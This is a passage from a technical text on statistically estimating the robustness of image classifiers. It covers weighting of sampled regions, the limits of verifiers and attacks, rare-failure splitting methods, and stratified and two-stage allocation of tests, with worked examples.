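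### Testing only the most probable cells

For images, Zhao and colleagues tested only the cells of the compressed space with the highest operational weight, not a random sample. They tested 170,000 cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, which takes about 20 and 43 hours at the reported 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell. The weighted results were the 3.7% and 23.4% given earlier.

Every cell above the cut-off has an inclusion probability of 1, and every other cell has a probability of 0. The result therefore has no sampling error, but it contains no information about the untested cells, which could be more or less robust than the tested ones. Rare inputs are often the least represented in the training data, which is a reason to suspect that the untested cells are less robust, but the test cannot confirm this.

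The evaluator can still calculate an upper limit by assuming that every untested cell fails. If the tested cells carry 99% of the weight, this adds one percentage point, raising 3.7% to 4.7% at worst. If they carry only 90%, the worst case is 13.7%. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much weight the tested cells carried in the image experiments, so readers cannot calculate a useful upper limit for the 3.7% estimate.

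The same number of random draws would have given a much more precise estimate. Failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. If 170,000 cells are drawn in proportion to weight, their average failure probability has a standard error of at most 0.5/√170,000, or 0.12 percentage points. For 23,000 cells, the limit is 0.33 points. Neither figure includes errors in the profile or the local checks, but the one-point bound doesn't either. Random draws are also easier to make. Finding the most probable cells requires searching for the peaks of the estimated density, whereas drawing from a kernel density estimate only requires picking a recorded input at random and adding noise drawn from the kernel.

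An evaluator who has already tested the top cells can keep those results and sample only from the rest. Suppose the top cells carry 99% of the weight. The evaluator includes them with certainty and draws 400 more from the remaining 1%, in proportion to weight. Every cell then has a known, non-zero inclusion probability, so the combined estimate is unbiased. The extra draws contribute a standard error of at most 0.01 × 0.5/√400, or 0.025 percentage points. Without them, the evaluator would have to allow for a worst-case error of a full point.

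### Drawing balls evenly and weighting them afterwards

Dong and colleagues did bring in random selection. Their frame has one ball for each recorded picture, after compression and decoding, and each ball has a weight from the kernel density estimate. They draw *k* balls with replacement, all with the same chance, and calculate

estimate = Σ *wᵢpᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where both sums run over the *k* draws. They then plot the estimate as *k* grows, alongside a plain average that gives every ball the same weight.

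On CIFAR-10, where the estimated profile was fairly flat, the weighted and plain averages were close. On MNIST, the weighted average was far below the plain one. Its variance went up and down as *k* grew, and its upper confidence bound stayed fairly loose, both of which Dong and colleagues put down to very uneven weights. Their largest runs gave these estimates:

| Network | Balls | Weighted estimate | Error on unaltered test pictures |
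|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 70,000 | 0.047% | 2.35% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 70,000 | 0.018% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 25,000 | 31.5% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 25,000 | 9.7% | 16.3% |

Adversarial training reduced the estimate by about two thirds on both datasets. But three of the four estimates are lower than the same network's error on unaltered test pictures, even though the measure should include those errors and add the effect of noise. One likely reason is that the frame includes training pictures. MNIST has exactly 70,000 pictures, of which 60,000 are for training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified almost none of its training pictures, so including them would pull its estimate well below 16.3%.

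That does not explain the low estimate for the ordinary MNIST network. Its plain average over the balls was higher than its 2.35% test error, so the weights alone reduced the estimate by a factor of about 50 or more. An MNIST network with identical training and test errors also came out at 3.7% in Zhao and colleagues' test of the most probable cells, which is 77 times the weighted estimate. Gaps this large are a reason to examine how the estimator uses its weights.

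The estimator is only approximately unbiased, although Dong and colleagues call it unbiased. Its numerator and denominator are both random, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Suppose half the balls in a frame have weight 9 and a failure probability of 1%, and the other half have weight 1 and a failure probability of 20%. The true weighted average is 2.9%. With a single draw, the weight cancels out and the estimate is either 1% or 20%, so it averages 10.5%. The estimate averages 6.7% with two draws, 3.2% with ten and about 2.93% with a hundred.

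This bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, so it would hardly matter in samples of many thousands unless a few balls held most of the weight. The evaluator could remove it by dividing by the known average weight of the whole frame instead of the average weight in the sample, which gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimator again. However, this often makes the estimate less accurate because it increases the variance. In the earlier example where every region had a failure probability of 5%, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate from a simple random sample had a standard error of 2.2 points, while the ratio would have been exactly 5% in every sample.

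### How many tests a weighted sample is worth

Uneven weights have a larger effect on the standard error. Dong and colleagues calculate the variance of their estimate as

(1/(*k* − 1)) × (Σ *wᵢpᵢ*² / Σ *wᵢ* − estimate²).

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the weighted variance of the failure probabilities. Dividing it by the number of tests gives the variance that an equally weighted sample would have, and Kalton and colleagues use it for exactly that purpose. To get the variance of the weighted sample, they multiply by the design effect, which is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance of an equally weighted sample of the same size. Dong and colleagues leave this step out. (They also leave out errors in the weights and in the local checks, which they assume are negligible.)

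The number of tests divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tests that would give the same precision. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, describe a common shortcut from the statistician Leslie Kish, which takes the design effect to be one plus the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. The effective sample size is then

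(Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*².

Suppose a sample of 1,000 balls contains 100 with weight 50 and 900 with weight 1. The weights add up to 5,900 and their squares to 250,900, so the effective sample size is 5,900²/250,900, or about 139. The 900 light balls take up 90% of the computation but carry 15% of the weight. If 5% of both the heavy and the light balls are non-robust, the standard error of the non-robust share is about 1.9 percentage points, 2.7 times the 0.7 points given by the formula without the design effect.

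Kish's shortcut works here because the heavy and light balls are equally likely to fail. It can be badly wrong when the weights are related to the results. Zipf and Valliant give the example of a sample of 50 mental health organisations, drawn in proportion to their number of beds, to estimate total spending. The shortcut gives a design effect of 6.26, which would make the sample worth only 8 equally weighted organisations. A formula that allows for the link between beds and spending gives 0.71, which makes the sample worth 70.

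Robustness tests could easily have a similar link, since common inputs may well be the ones a network handles best. Suppose all 100 heavy balls are robust and 20% of the 900 light ones are not. The non-robust share is then 3.1%. The variance formula without a design effect gives a standard error of 0.54 points, and multiplying by 2.7 raises that to 1.46. Both are too high. A more reliable approximation takes each ball's weight and result together:

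variance ≈ Σ *wᵢ*²(*pᵢ* − estimate)² / (Σ *wᵢ*)².

This gives a standard error of 0.34 points. The formula that Dong and colleagues use can therefore produce a result that is too low or too high, depending on where the failures are.

Kish's shortcut is still useful for planning because it needs only the weights, so the evaluator can calculate it for the whole frame before running any local checks. If, by this shortcut, 1,000 tests would give only as much precision as 139 equally weighted ones, drawing the balls in proportion to their weights usually makes better use of the same number of tests. The evaluator can then take a plain average of the results and use the ordinary variance formula for equally weighted draws.

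### Using the operational profile twice

Whether to weight the balls by density depends on how they got into the frame. Dong and colleagues assume that the recorded data are a random sample from the operational profile. In that case, the frame already has more balls for common kinds of input than for rare ones, so an even draw selects the common kinds more often. Weighting by density would then count the profile twice.

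Out of *m* recorded inputs, about *mwᵢ* fall in cell *i*, so an even draw of *k* balls selects that cell about *kwᵢ* times on average. Dividing the cell's contribution, *wᵢpᵢ*, by this expected count leaves *pᵢ*/*k*, so the correct estimate is the plain average. If the cells are of equal size, weighting by density instead gives an estimate that tends towards Σ *wᵢ*²*pᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*².

Suppose an input space consists of two zones of equal volume. The first receives 90% of the inputs and has a failure probability of 1%, while the second receives 10% and has a failure probability of 20%. The true average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. About 90% of the recorded inputs come from the first zone, and each has nine times the density weight of an input from the second. The weighted estimate therefore converges to (0.81 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%)/0.82, or about 1.2%, so testing more balls does not correct the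 error.

The error makes a classifier look better whenever failures are concentrated in rare inputs, and it disappears when the profile is flat. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' results, where the weights made little difference on CIFAR-10 but a very large one on MNIST. If their data do follow the operational profile, the plain average they plot for comparison is the better estimate of the average failure probability over the frame. For the ordinary MNIST network, that estimate would be above 2.35% instead of 0.047%.

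Density weights are correct when the frame lists each cell once, however many recorded inputs the cell contains. Each cell appears once in the sum in both groups' two-dimensional experiments, and once in Zhao and colleagues' ranking of cells in the compressed space. Montaquila and Kalton similarly describe an ideal frame as one that lists every member of the population exactly once and nothing else. A frame of balls around recorded inputs, by contrast, repeatedly lists the parts of the input space where recorded inputs are concentrated.

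Density weights would also be right if the data had been collected evenly across the input space. Most real datasets are neither even nor faithful to the operational profile. For these datasets, the right weight for a recorded input is its probability in use divided by its probability in the collection. Suppose a road-sign dataset contains equal numbers of speed-limit signs and stop signs, but 80% of the signs that a car passes are speed-limit signs. If the recorded signs of each kind are representative of those the car passes, the balls around speed-limit signs should have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and those around stop signs a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

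## Dividing the budget between more regions and more tests per region

With a fixed amount of computing time, an evaluator can test many regions briefly or a few regions thoroughly. The right balance depends on the summary number they want and the local check they use. To estimate the average failure probability, spreading the tests over many regions is usually better. For the non-robust share, a check that is too brief gives wrong answers, and testing more regions does not correct them.

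### What each local check can get wrong

An attack searches a region for a misclassified input, usually by changing the seed step by step in whatever direction most raises the score of a wrong class. Finding one proves that the region is non-robust, but an attack is a heuristic search and can miss failures, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Attacks therefore tend to underestimate the share of regions that are non-robust.

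A formal verifier tries to prove that a region is robust, meaning that it contains no failure. The region is robust if the largest lead that any wrong class can have over the right one, anywhere in the region, is negative. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether this is true, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so evaluators set a time limit. An incomplete verifier is faster because it replaces the network's equations with simpler ones that allow every output the network can produce, plus some that it cannot. This gives an upper bound on the lead. A negative bound proves that the region is robust, but a positive one is inconclusive because the failure may exist only in the simplified equations. Incomplete verifiers therefore reject some robust regions but never approve a non-robust one.

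Random sampling runs the network on random inputs from the region and returns the fraction it misclassifies. This fraction is an unbiased estimate of the region's failure probability, but random sampling is an unreliable way to find out whether the region contains any failures. If the failure probability is 0.1%, 100 random tests will all pass about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

### Upper and lower limits on the non-robust share

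An attack can miss non-robust regions, and a verifier can fail to prove that robust regions are robust, so together they give lower and upper limits on the non-robust share. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small MNIST networks, Grad-NN and LP-NN, at a radius of 0.1. SDP-cert, a slow, precise verifier, proved that 88% of the regions were robust for each network. An attack succeeded in 10% of the regions for Grad-NN and 12% for LP-NN. The non-robust share of the tested regions is therefore between 10% and 12% for Grad-NN and almost exactly 12% for LP-NN.

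A much faster verifier, LP-cert, proved only 42% of the regions robust for Grad-NN and 82% for LP-NN, which widens the limits to 10–58% and 12–18%. Anyone using LP-cert alone would conclude that LP-NN is about twice as robust as Grad-NN, although SDP-cert found no difference. This is probably because LP-NN's training used the same kind of approximation as LP-cert, which makes the network easier for LP-cert to verify.

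These limits describe only the tested regions, so the evaluator still has to allow for sampling error. SDP-cert took an average of 329 minutes per region, or about 23 days for 100 regions. A non-robust share of 12% estimated from 100 regions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the two-point gap between Grad-NN's limits. In that case, testing more regions would improve the estimate more than using a better verifier would.

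### Why dropping timed-out regions causes bias

Suppose an evaluator runs a complete verifier on 400 regions. It proves 330 robust, finds failures in 30 and runs out of time on the other 40. The non-robust share of the sample is then between 7.5% and 17.5%. Dropping the 40 unresolved regions gives 30/360, or 8.3%, which is right only if those regions are non-robust as often as the rest. If half of them are non-robust, the sample's true share is 12.5% and the estimate is 4.2 points too low. This bias, like the bias from a gap in the sampling frame, does not shrink as the sample grows.

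Unresolved regions are probably non-robust more often than average. A verifier can usually verify regions far from any class boundary quickly, and an attack quickly finds failures in very weak ones, which leaves the borderline cases. Maleki and colleagues found that the average running time rose at a radius of 0.15, where more regions were borderline, and fell at 0.25, where many were clearly non-robust. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Their verifier tests similar regions as a group, then separately analyses any it cannot prove robust that way. In one set of tests on pictures of the digit 3, at least half of the regions that needed separate analysis were non-robust, compared with 3% to 16% among all correctly classified pictures of that digit, depending on the network.

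Certified accuracy, the figure usually published, counts every timeout as a failure. This is cautious, but it makes the result depend on the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues verified CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of two brightness steps, with limits of 1,000 and 100 seconds per region. For one training method, the shorter limit reduced the total time from 1,311 to 208 hours, or from 47 to 7.5 seconds per region. Each region that reached the 100-second limit used all 100 seconds, so that limit left at most 7.5% of regions unresolved. Those regions could each use at most another 900 seconds under the longer limit, so at least 4.4% must have been unresolved to account for the difference in total time. Under the longer limit, at most 4.7% of regions can have used all 1,000 seconds and remained unresolved.

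Testing 200 regions at the longer time limit takes as long as testing about 1,260 at the shorter one. If 40% of regions are non-robust, testing the larger number reduces the sampling standard error from 3.5 to 1.4 percentage points, which easily justifies leaving a few more regions unresolved. With 10,000 regions, the standard error is already about 0.5 points, so extra time is better spent on the unresolved regions. Kaulen and colleagues found that the shorter limit was enough to identify the best networks, although it slightly understated the number of provably robust regions.

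### Finding rare failures by splitting

Random sampling takes many tests when failures are rare. For a failure probability *p*, the standard error after *n* tests is about 1/√(*np*) of the true value, so a standard error of 10% requires about 100/*p* tests. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* gives the same rule in powers of ten. If one input in ten billion fails, a single region would need about a trillion tests.

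Webb and colleagues instead use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They score each input by how far the best wrong class is ahead of the right one, so a score of zero or more means a failure. With their standard settings, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the region and score them.
2. Set a level at the score that the top 10% of inputs reach. The chance that a random input reaches this level is about 0.1.
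3. Discard the other 90%, then copy the remaining inputs at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or takes the score below the level. This gradually turns the duplicates into fresh random inputs from the part of the region above the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new inputs until at least 10% of them are failures. The last fraction is the share that are failures.
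6. Multiply all the fractions together.

If the first four fractions are 10% each and a quarter of the fifth set of inputs are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.25, or one in 40,000. If the region contains no failures, the levels never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. In one experiment they set the minimum to e^−250, or about 10^−109.

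The method is efficient because a fraction near 10% is easy to estimate. With 10,000 independent inputs, each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. A failure probability of one in ten billion is a product of ten such fractions, whose relative variances add up to 0.009, so the relative standard error is about 9.5%. The nine rounds of random steps take 90 million runs of the network, while plain sampling would take roughly a trillion to reach the same precision. The advantage disappears for more common failures. At one failure in 100,000, these settings take 40 million runs to reach a precision that plain sampling reaches with about 22 million.

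Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had established that 172 of 500 specified properties could fail and 328 could not. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no failure for 8 of the 172, while splitting found failures for all of them. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328.

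Splitting is unbiased only if the inputs at each level are a perfectly random sample of the inputs above that level. In practice, they start as copies and need enough steps to spread out. Larger images needed more steps to reach the same accuracy, and keeping more than the top 10% at each level increased the bias. For a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, even after Webb and colleagues reduced the number of inputs from 10,000 to 300 to fit in memory. At that rate, 1,000 regions would take between 3.5 and 10 days.

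The score also has to rise as inputs get closer to a failure. If the failures lie in a small area surrounded by inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently, the method may never reach them. Some failures, such as a language model breaking a safety policy, have no obvious score. *SCARCE* (2026) extends splitting to these cases by learning the score from data.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) is a faster method that estimates the probability of rare failures from a few hundred random inputs. It records the highest score that the network gives to a wrong class for each input, fits a bell curve to these scores, and calculates the chance of exceeding a threshold such as 60%. In one region the scores averaged 49.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which implies a failure probability of about 4%. But the scores fitted a bell curve for fewer than 13% of CIFAR-10 test pictures.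 For the others, the method transforms the scores mathematically and checks the fit again. If they still do not fit, it returns no result, and dropping those regions can cause the same bias as dropping timeouts. Even a good fit to a few hundred inputs is weak evidence about one-in-a-million events, since the sample almost certainly contains none.

### How many regions and how many tests

Suppose the evaluator draws *k* regions in proportion to their operational weights, with replacement, and runs *m* random tests in each. The average failure fraction is an unbiased estimate of the average failure probability, with variance

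*B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*).

Here *B* = Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² is the between-region variance, which measures how much failure probabilities differ between regions. *W* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is the within-region variance, which comes from testing only some of each region's inputs. The textbook chapter *Two-stage cluster random sampling* gives the same formula for soil surveys, in which researchers choose squares on a map and then sample several points in each.

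More tests per region reduce only the second term. If *c*₁ is the cost of opening a region and *c*₂ the cost of one test, the total cost is *k*(*c*₁ + *c*₂*m*). Multiplying the variance by the cost cancels *k* and leaves

(*B* + *W*/*m*)(*c*₁ + *c*₂*m*) = *Bc*₁ + *Wc*₂ + *Bc*₂*m* + *Wc*₁/*m*.

For a fixed budget, the best *m* makes this product as small as possible. Setting its derivative, *Bc*₂ − *Wc*₁/*m*², to zero gives

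*m* = √(*c*₁*W*/(*c*₂*B*)).

The budget does not appear in this formula. As Snijders (2001) notes in *Sampling*, a larger budget should therefore be used to test more regions, with the same number of tests in each.

Suppose *B* = 0.01 and *W* = 0.02, which correspond to an average failure probability of about 3.1%. Opening a region uses 100 units of a 100,000-unit budget, and each test uses 1 unit. The formula gives *m* = √200, or about 14.

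| Tests per region | Regions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 0.0055 |
| 5 | 952 | 0.0038 |
| 14 | 877 | 0.0036 |
| 50 | 667 | 0.0039 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.0105 |

With 1,000 tests in each of 91 regions, the standard error is almost three times the minimum. Even with unlimited tests in those regions, it would still be about 0.0105, because nearly all of the error comes from having so few regions. Reducing it to 0.0036 with 1,000 tests per region would require about 8.5 times the original budget.

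Any number of tests per region from 5 to 50 gives a standard error within 10% of the best, so rough values of *B* and *W* from a small pilot sample are good enough. The variance of the observed failure fractions overestimates *B* because it also includes testing noise of *W*/*m*. With two tests per region, the average pilot estimate of *B* would be 0.02 instead of 0.01. The evaluator can subtract an estimate of *W*/*m*, and *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) develops other corrections for the same bias. Even without a correction, the evaluator would choose 10 tests per region, which is almost as good as 14.

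### When one test per region is enough

If adding a region uses none of the budget, the best design for estimating the average failure probability is one test per region. The evaluator draws a new operational input for each test, adds one random disturbance and checks the answer. In the example, 100,000 tests in separate regions give a standard error of 0.00055, while 1,000 tests in each of 100 regions give 0.010. The second design needs 334 times as many tests to match the precision of the first. Snijders gives this ratio as 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests per region and ρ is the between-region share of the total variance, here one third.

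Adding a region takes little extra work when the evaluator already has a large store of labelled pictures, but the store may run out. With 10,000 labelled pictures and a budget of a million tests, the evaluator has to run 100 tests around each picture or collect more pictures. Labels can also be expensive. If having a specialist label each medical scan costs a million times as much as one run of the network, the formula gives about 1,400 tests per region for the same *B* and *W*.

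Very rare failures can also justify more work in each region. If the failure probability is around one in ten billion everywhere, one test per region will almost never find a failure within a realistic budget, while splitting can measure each region fairly accurately. This reasoning applies only if failures are rare in every region. Suppose one region in 1,000 has a failure probability of 1% and the rest have one in ten billion. The average is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the bad regions. Splitting in 100 regions would miss all the bad ones about 90% of the time, and would then report an average about 100,000 times too low. Ten million single tests in different regions would estimate the true average to within about 10%.

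### Why the non-robust share needs more tests per region

To estimate the non-robust share, the evaluator has to classify each region as robust or non-robust, and too few tests per region lead to misclassifications. Suppose 10% of regions have a failure probability of 0.1% and the rest have no failures, so the strict non-robust share is 10%. The evaluator can run 100,000 random tests, and opening a new region uses none of that budget. It classifies a region as non-robust if any test fails. The overall error in this table is the square root of the average squared error, which combines bias and sampling variation.

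| Tests per region | Regions | Average estimate | Standard error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6.3% | 2.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 50 | 8.6% | 4.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 | 20 | 9.9% | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |

With 100 tests per region, the standard error is very small, but the estimate is about a tenth of the true value. Using 1,000 to 2,000 tests per region works best here, though the error is still large. An attack that finds most of the failures with a few hundred runs of the network would be much better.

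Under the more lenient definition, random tests can err in either direction, especially in regions whose failure probability is near the threshold. If few regions are that close, the bias falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, so the average squared error behaves like 1/*k* + 1/*m*². *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) analyses this kind of trade-off. To keep the two terms balanced, the number of regions must grow with the square of the number of tests per region. Halving the root-mean-square error then takes four times as many regions and twice as many tests in each, or eight times the budget.

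The evaluator can use fewer tests by stopping early in regions whose failure probability is clearly above or below the threshold and running more tests in the close cases. With the adaptive method in *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018), halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many tests instead of eight. These rates do not apply to the strict definition, because its threshold is zero and many regions have failure probabilities at or very near zero.

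### Verifying regions in stages or in groups

Recent work on formal verification reduces the time spent on each region without making the check less thorough. Maleki and colleagues use a cascade, which runs a fast verifier on every region and a slow one only on the regions that remain unproved. If the fast verifier takes *T*₁ per region and proves a fraction *a* of the regions robust, and the slow one takes *T*₂ per region, the average time per region is *T*₁ + (1 − *a*)*T*₂. LP-cert took very little time and proved 42% of Grad-NN's regions robust, so the average fell from 329 minutes to 191. For LP-NN, where LP-cert proved 82%, it fell to 59 minutes. In both cases the cascade still proved 88% of the regions robust.

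Maleki and colleagues also split SDP-cert into stages, beginning with a simplified version and skipping refinements that made little difference. This reduced the average time to 111 minutes for Grad-NN and 35 for LP-NN. An evaluator could then test 9.5 times as many LP-NN regions as with SDP-cert alone in the same time, which would reduce the sampling standard error by about two thirds. Staging saves less time when many regions are non-robust, because those regions can pass through every stage without a proof. Running an attack first removes most of them with little computation.

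A cascade can also prove more regions robust than its best verifier does alone. In another test, LP-cert proved 14% of the regions robust, SDP-cert 22%, and the two together 36%. They proved none of the same regions, although SDP-cert should in theory have proved nearly all those that LP-cert did. Maleki and colleagues explain that SDP-cert's calculations often fail to converge.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen save time by verifying similar regions together. Their system, BaVerLy, groups pictures that activate nearly the same parts of the network. It analyses each region separately through the early layers, then tries to prove the whole group robust in one calculation. If that fails, BaVerLy removes the region that looks most suspect, analyses it alone and continues with the others. It is a complete verifier, so the grouping does not affect the answers. On sets of 100 pictures from the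 same class, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the regions one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the total from 24 hours to 6. In a separate test on 88 correctly classified digits, it proved 69 regions robust, while an incomplete verifier proved 56.

The networks in these tests were small, with at most 7,144 of the units that make verification difficult. The CIFAR-10 tests used a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step and far below the usual 0.031, so the speed-up may not hold at the usual radius. Grouping gave a smaller speed-up on sets of 100 pictures from mixed classes, where BaVerLy was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast as one-by-one verification.

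To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator should draw the random sample first and then group the regions in it. Choosing regions because they are easy to verify together would favour common, similar-looking inputs and change the inclusion probabilities in ways the evaluator could not easily calculate.

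## Sampling separately from groups of similar regions

On average, a simple random sample of 400 from the made-up population contains 20 of the 500 small-margin regions, but one sample might contain 12 and another 28. Those regions make up 5% of the population but include 39% of its non-robust regions, so the estimate varies with how many of them are drawn. The evaluator can remove this source of error by deciding in advance how many regions to test from each margin group. Statisticians call this stratified sampling and each group a stratum.

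### The stratified estimate and its variance

The evaluator starts by assigning every region in the sampling frame to exactly one stratum. Stratum *h* holds a share *Wₕ* of the operational weight. The evaluator draws *nₕ* regions from it at random, in proportion to their operational weights, and averages the results of the local checks to get *p̂ₕ*. The estimate for the whole population is

Σ *Wₕp̂ₕ*.

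Each *p̂ₕ* is an unbiased estimate of the true value in its stratum, *pₕ*, and Σ *Wₕpₕ* is the true value for the population. The estimate is therefore unbiased however the evaluator groups the regions. A poor grouping only makes it less precise. Draws from different strata are independent, so their variances add up:

variance = Σ *Wₕ*²*Sₕ*²/*nₕ*.

Here *Sₕ* is the standard deviation of the results within stratum *h*. For the non-robust share, where every result is 0 or 1, it equals √(*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*)). In the example, *Sₕ* is 0.14 for large margins, 0.40 for medium and 0.49 for small.

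Differences between strata do not appear in this formula, so the ideal strata are very different from each other and uniform inside. Kumar and Raj (2016) derive the formula for classifier accuracy in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*. They note that in the extreme case, where the classifier is always right in some strata and always wrong in the others, one test per stratum would give its exact accuracy.

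### Dividing the checks among the strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the checks equal to its weight. In the example, that means 320, 60 and 20 checks, and the standard error falls from 1.32 percentage points to 1.14. Compared with simple random sampling, the variance falls by

(1/*n*) Σ *Wₕ*(*pₕ* − *p*)²,

where *p* is the true value for the population. This amount cannot be negative, so proportional allocation is never less precise than simple random sampling, apart from a tiny possible loss when some strata contain only a few regions.

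Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman, also considers how much the results vary within each stratum. Adding one check to stratum *h* reduces the variance by about (*WₕSₕ*/*nₕ*)². Under proportional allocation, an extra check on a small-margin region therefore reduces the variance about 12 times as much as an extra check on a large-margin region. The evaluator can improve the estimate by moving checks from large margins to small ones, although each move helps less than the one before. No further move helps once *WₕSₕ*/*nₕ* is the same in every stratum. The best number of checks is therefore proportional to the stratum's weight times its standard deviation:

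*nₕ* = *n* × *WₕSₕ* / Σ *WₕSₕ*,

where the sum runs over all strata. The variance is then (Σ *WₕSₕ*)²/*n*. In the example, *WₕSₕ* is 0.112, 0.060 and 0.024, which gives 228, 122 and 50 checks and a standard error of 0.98 points. A simple random sample would need about 728 checks to match that.

Under proportional allocation, every region has the same inclusion probability, so the plain average of the 400 results is the correct estimate. With a Neyman sample, the plain average would be wrong. The 400 checks would find about 59 non-robust regions, or 14.7%, almost twice the true 7.6%. The evaluator has to average each stratum separately and then apply the stratum weights, which gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.6%. Each large-margin result then counts for 35 regions and each small-margin result for 10.

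These calculations assume that every check takes the same time. Formal verifiers often take longest on borderline regions, which probably have small margins. For a fixed total time, the best number of checks in each stratum is proportional to *WₕSₕ* divided by the square root of the time per check. If small-margin regions take four times as long as the others, the ratio of small-margin checks to other checks should be half what it would be with equal times.

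### Choosing the strata

The evaluator must be able to assign every region to a stratum before testing it. Class is a familiar way to define strata. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) tested a network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit. They used 100 test images, ten of each digit. For each image, they calculated a radius within which the network's answer should shift by no more than 10 degrees. With their best method, 95% of the images had both an accurate answer and a radius of at least 0.15, but this fell to 54% for a radius of at least 0.20.

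For a simple random sample of 100, a result of 54% has a standard error of 5.0 points. Testing ten images per digit reduces this error substantially only if some digits are much harder than others. If the true rate were 44% for five of the digits and 64% for the other five, the standard error would only fall to 4.9 points. Stratifying by class guarantees that every class is in the sample, but it may add little precision. If some digits appear more often than others in use, the evaluator has to reweight the ten averages.

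A proxy score such as the model's confidence or margin often separates failures better. It takes one run of the network per seed and requires no label, so an evaluator can score a very large frame. Kumar and Raj compared seven ways of dividing the scores into two to ten strata, including groups of equal size, score ranges of equal width and clustering. No method was best on all three datasets, and precision changed little beyond a moderate number of strata. Fogliato and colleagues proved that, under proportional allocation, if the score is the true probability that the model is correct, the best strata are those with the least spread of scores inside them. The *k*-means clustering algorithm is designed to find such strata.

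Another option is to cluster the inputs by their features, the numbers the network computes internally to represent each picture. Fogliato and colleagues compared these options on 34 image-classification tasks, using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. They formed ten strata and used proportional allocation. The table gives the variance of the accuracy estimate as a fraction of the variance under simple random sampling, so lower is better. The score in the last column is the probability that a larger CLIP model assigns to the tested model's answer.

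| Dataset | Feature clusters | Model's own confidence | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| DMLab Frames (simulated scenes) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The larger model's score usually worked best, and on MNIST it made each label as useful as more than five from a simple random sample. On DMLab Frames nothing helped, because the scores were much the same whether the model was right or wrong, but proportional allocation did no harm there.

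Evaluators can also define strata by operating conditions, such as daylight, night and snow. This is useful when they need a separate result for each condition, though separate results may require more checks than the overall estimate does. For a stratum with a non-robust share of 60%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 checks and 7 points with 50.

Wrong stratum weights bias the estimate, even though poorly chosen strata do not. If the evaluator takes the weights from clean development pictures, of which 83% have large margins and 2% have small ones, the estimate averages 5.9% instead of 7.6%, however many regions the evaluator tests. Weights from a large random sample of operational inputs add little error. If the 10,000 regions are such a sample from a much larger population, uncertainty about the weights raises the standard error of the Neyman estimate only from 0.98 to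 0.99 points.

A stratum that receives no checks causes bias, just as a gap in the sampling frame does. Rounding can cause this, since a stratum with 0.1% of the weight would be allocated 0.4 of 400 checks, which rounds to zero. Merging a very small stratum with a similar one before testing avoids this. Each stratum needs at least two checks, because a single result gives no information about the variation within the stratum.

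### When the standard deviations are guesses

Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that the evaluator does not know before testing. Rough guesses are often good enough, as the table below shows for the example. In every row, the evaluator runs 400 checks and weights the results correctly.

| Allocation | Checks on large, medium and small margins | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman, true rates known | 228, 122, 50 | 0.98 points |
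| Neyman, rates guessed as 5%, 20% and 50% | 269, 93, 38 | 1.01 points |
| Equal numbers | 134, 133, 133 | 1.12 points |
| Proportional | 320, 60, 20 | 1.14 points |
| Neyman, large-margin rate guessed as 0.1% | 92, 219, 89 | 1.26 points |

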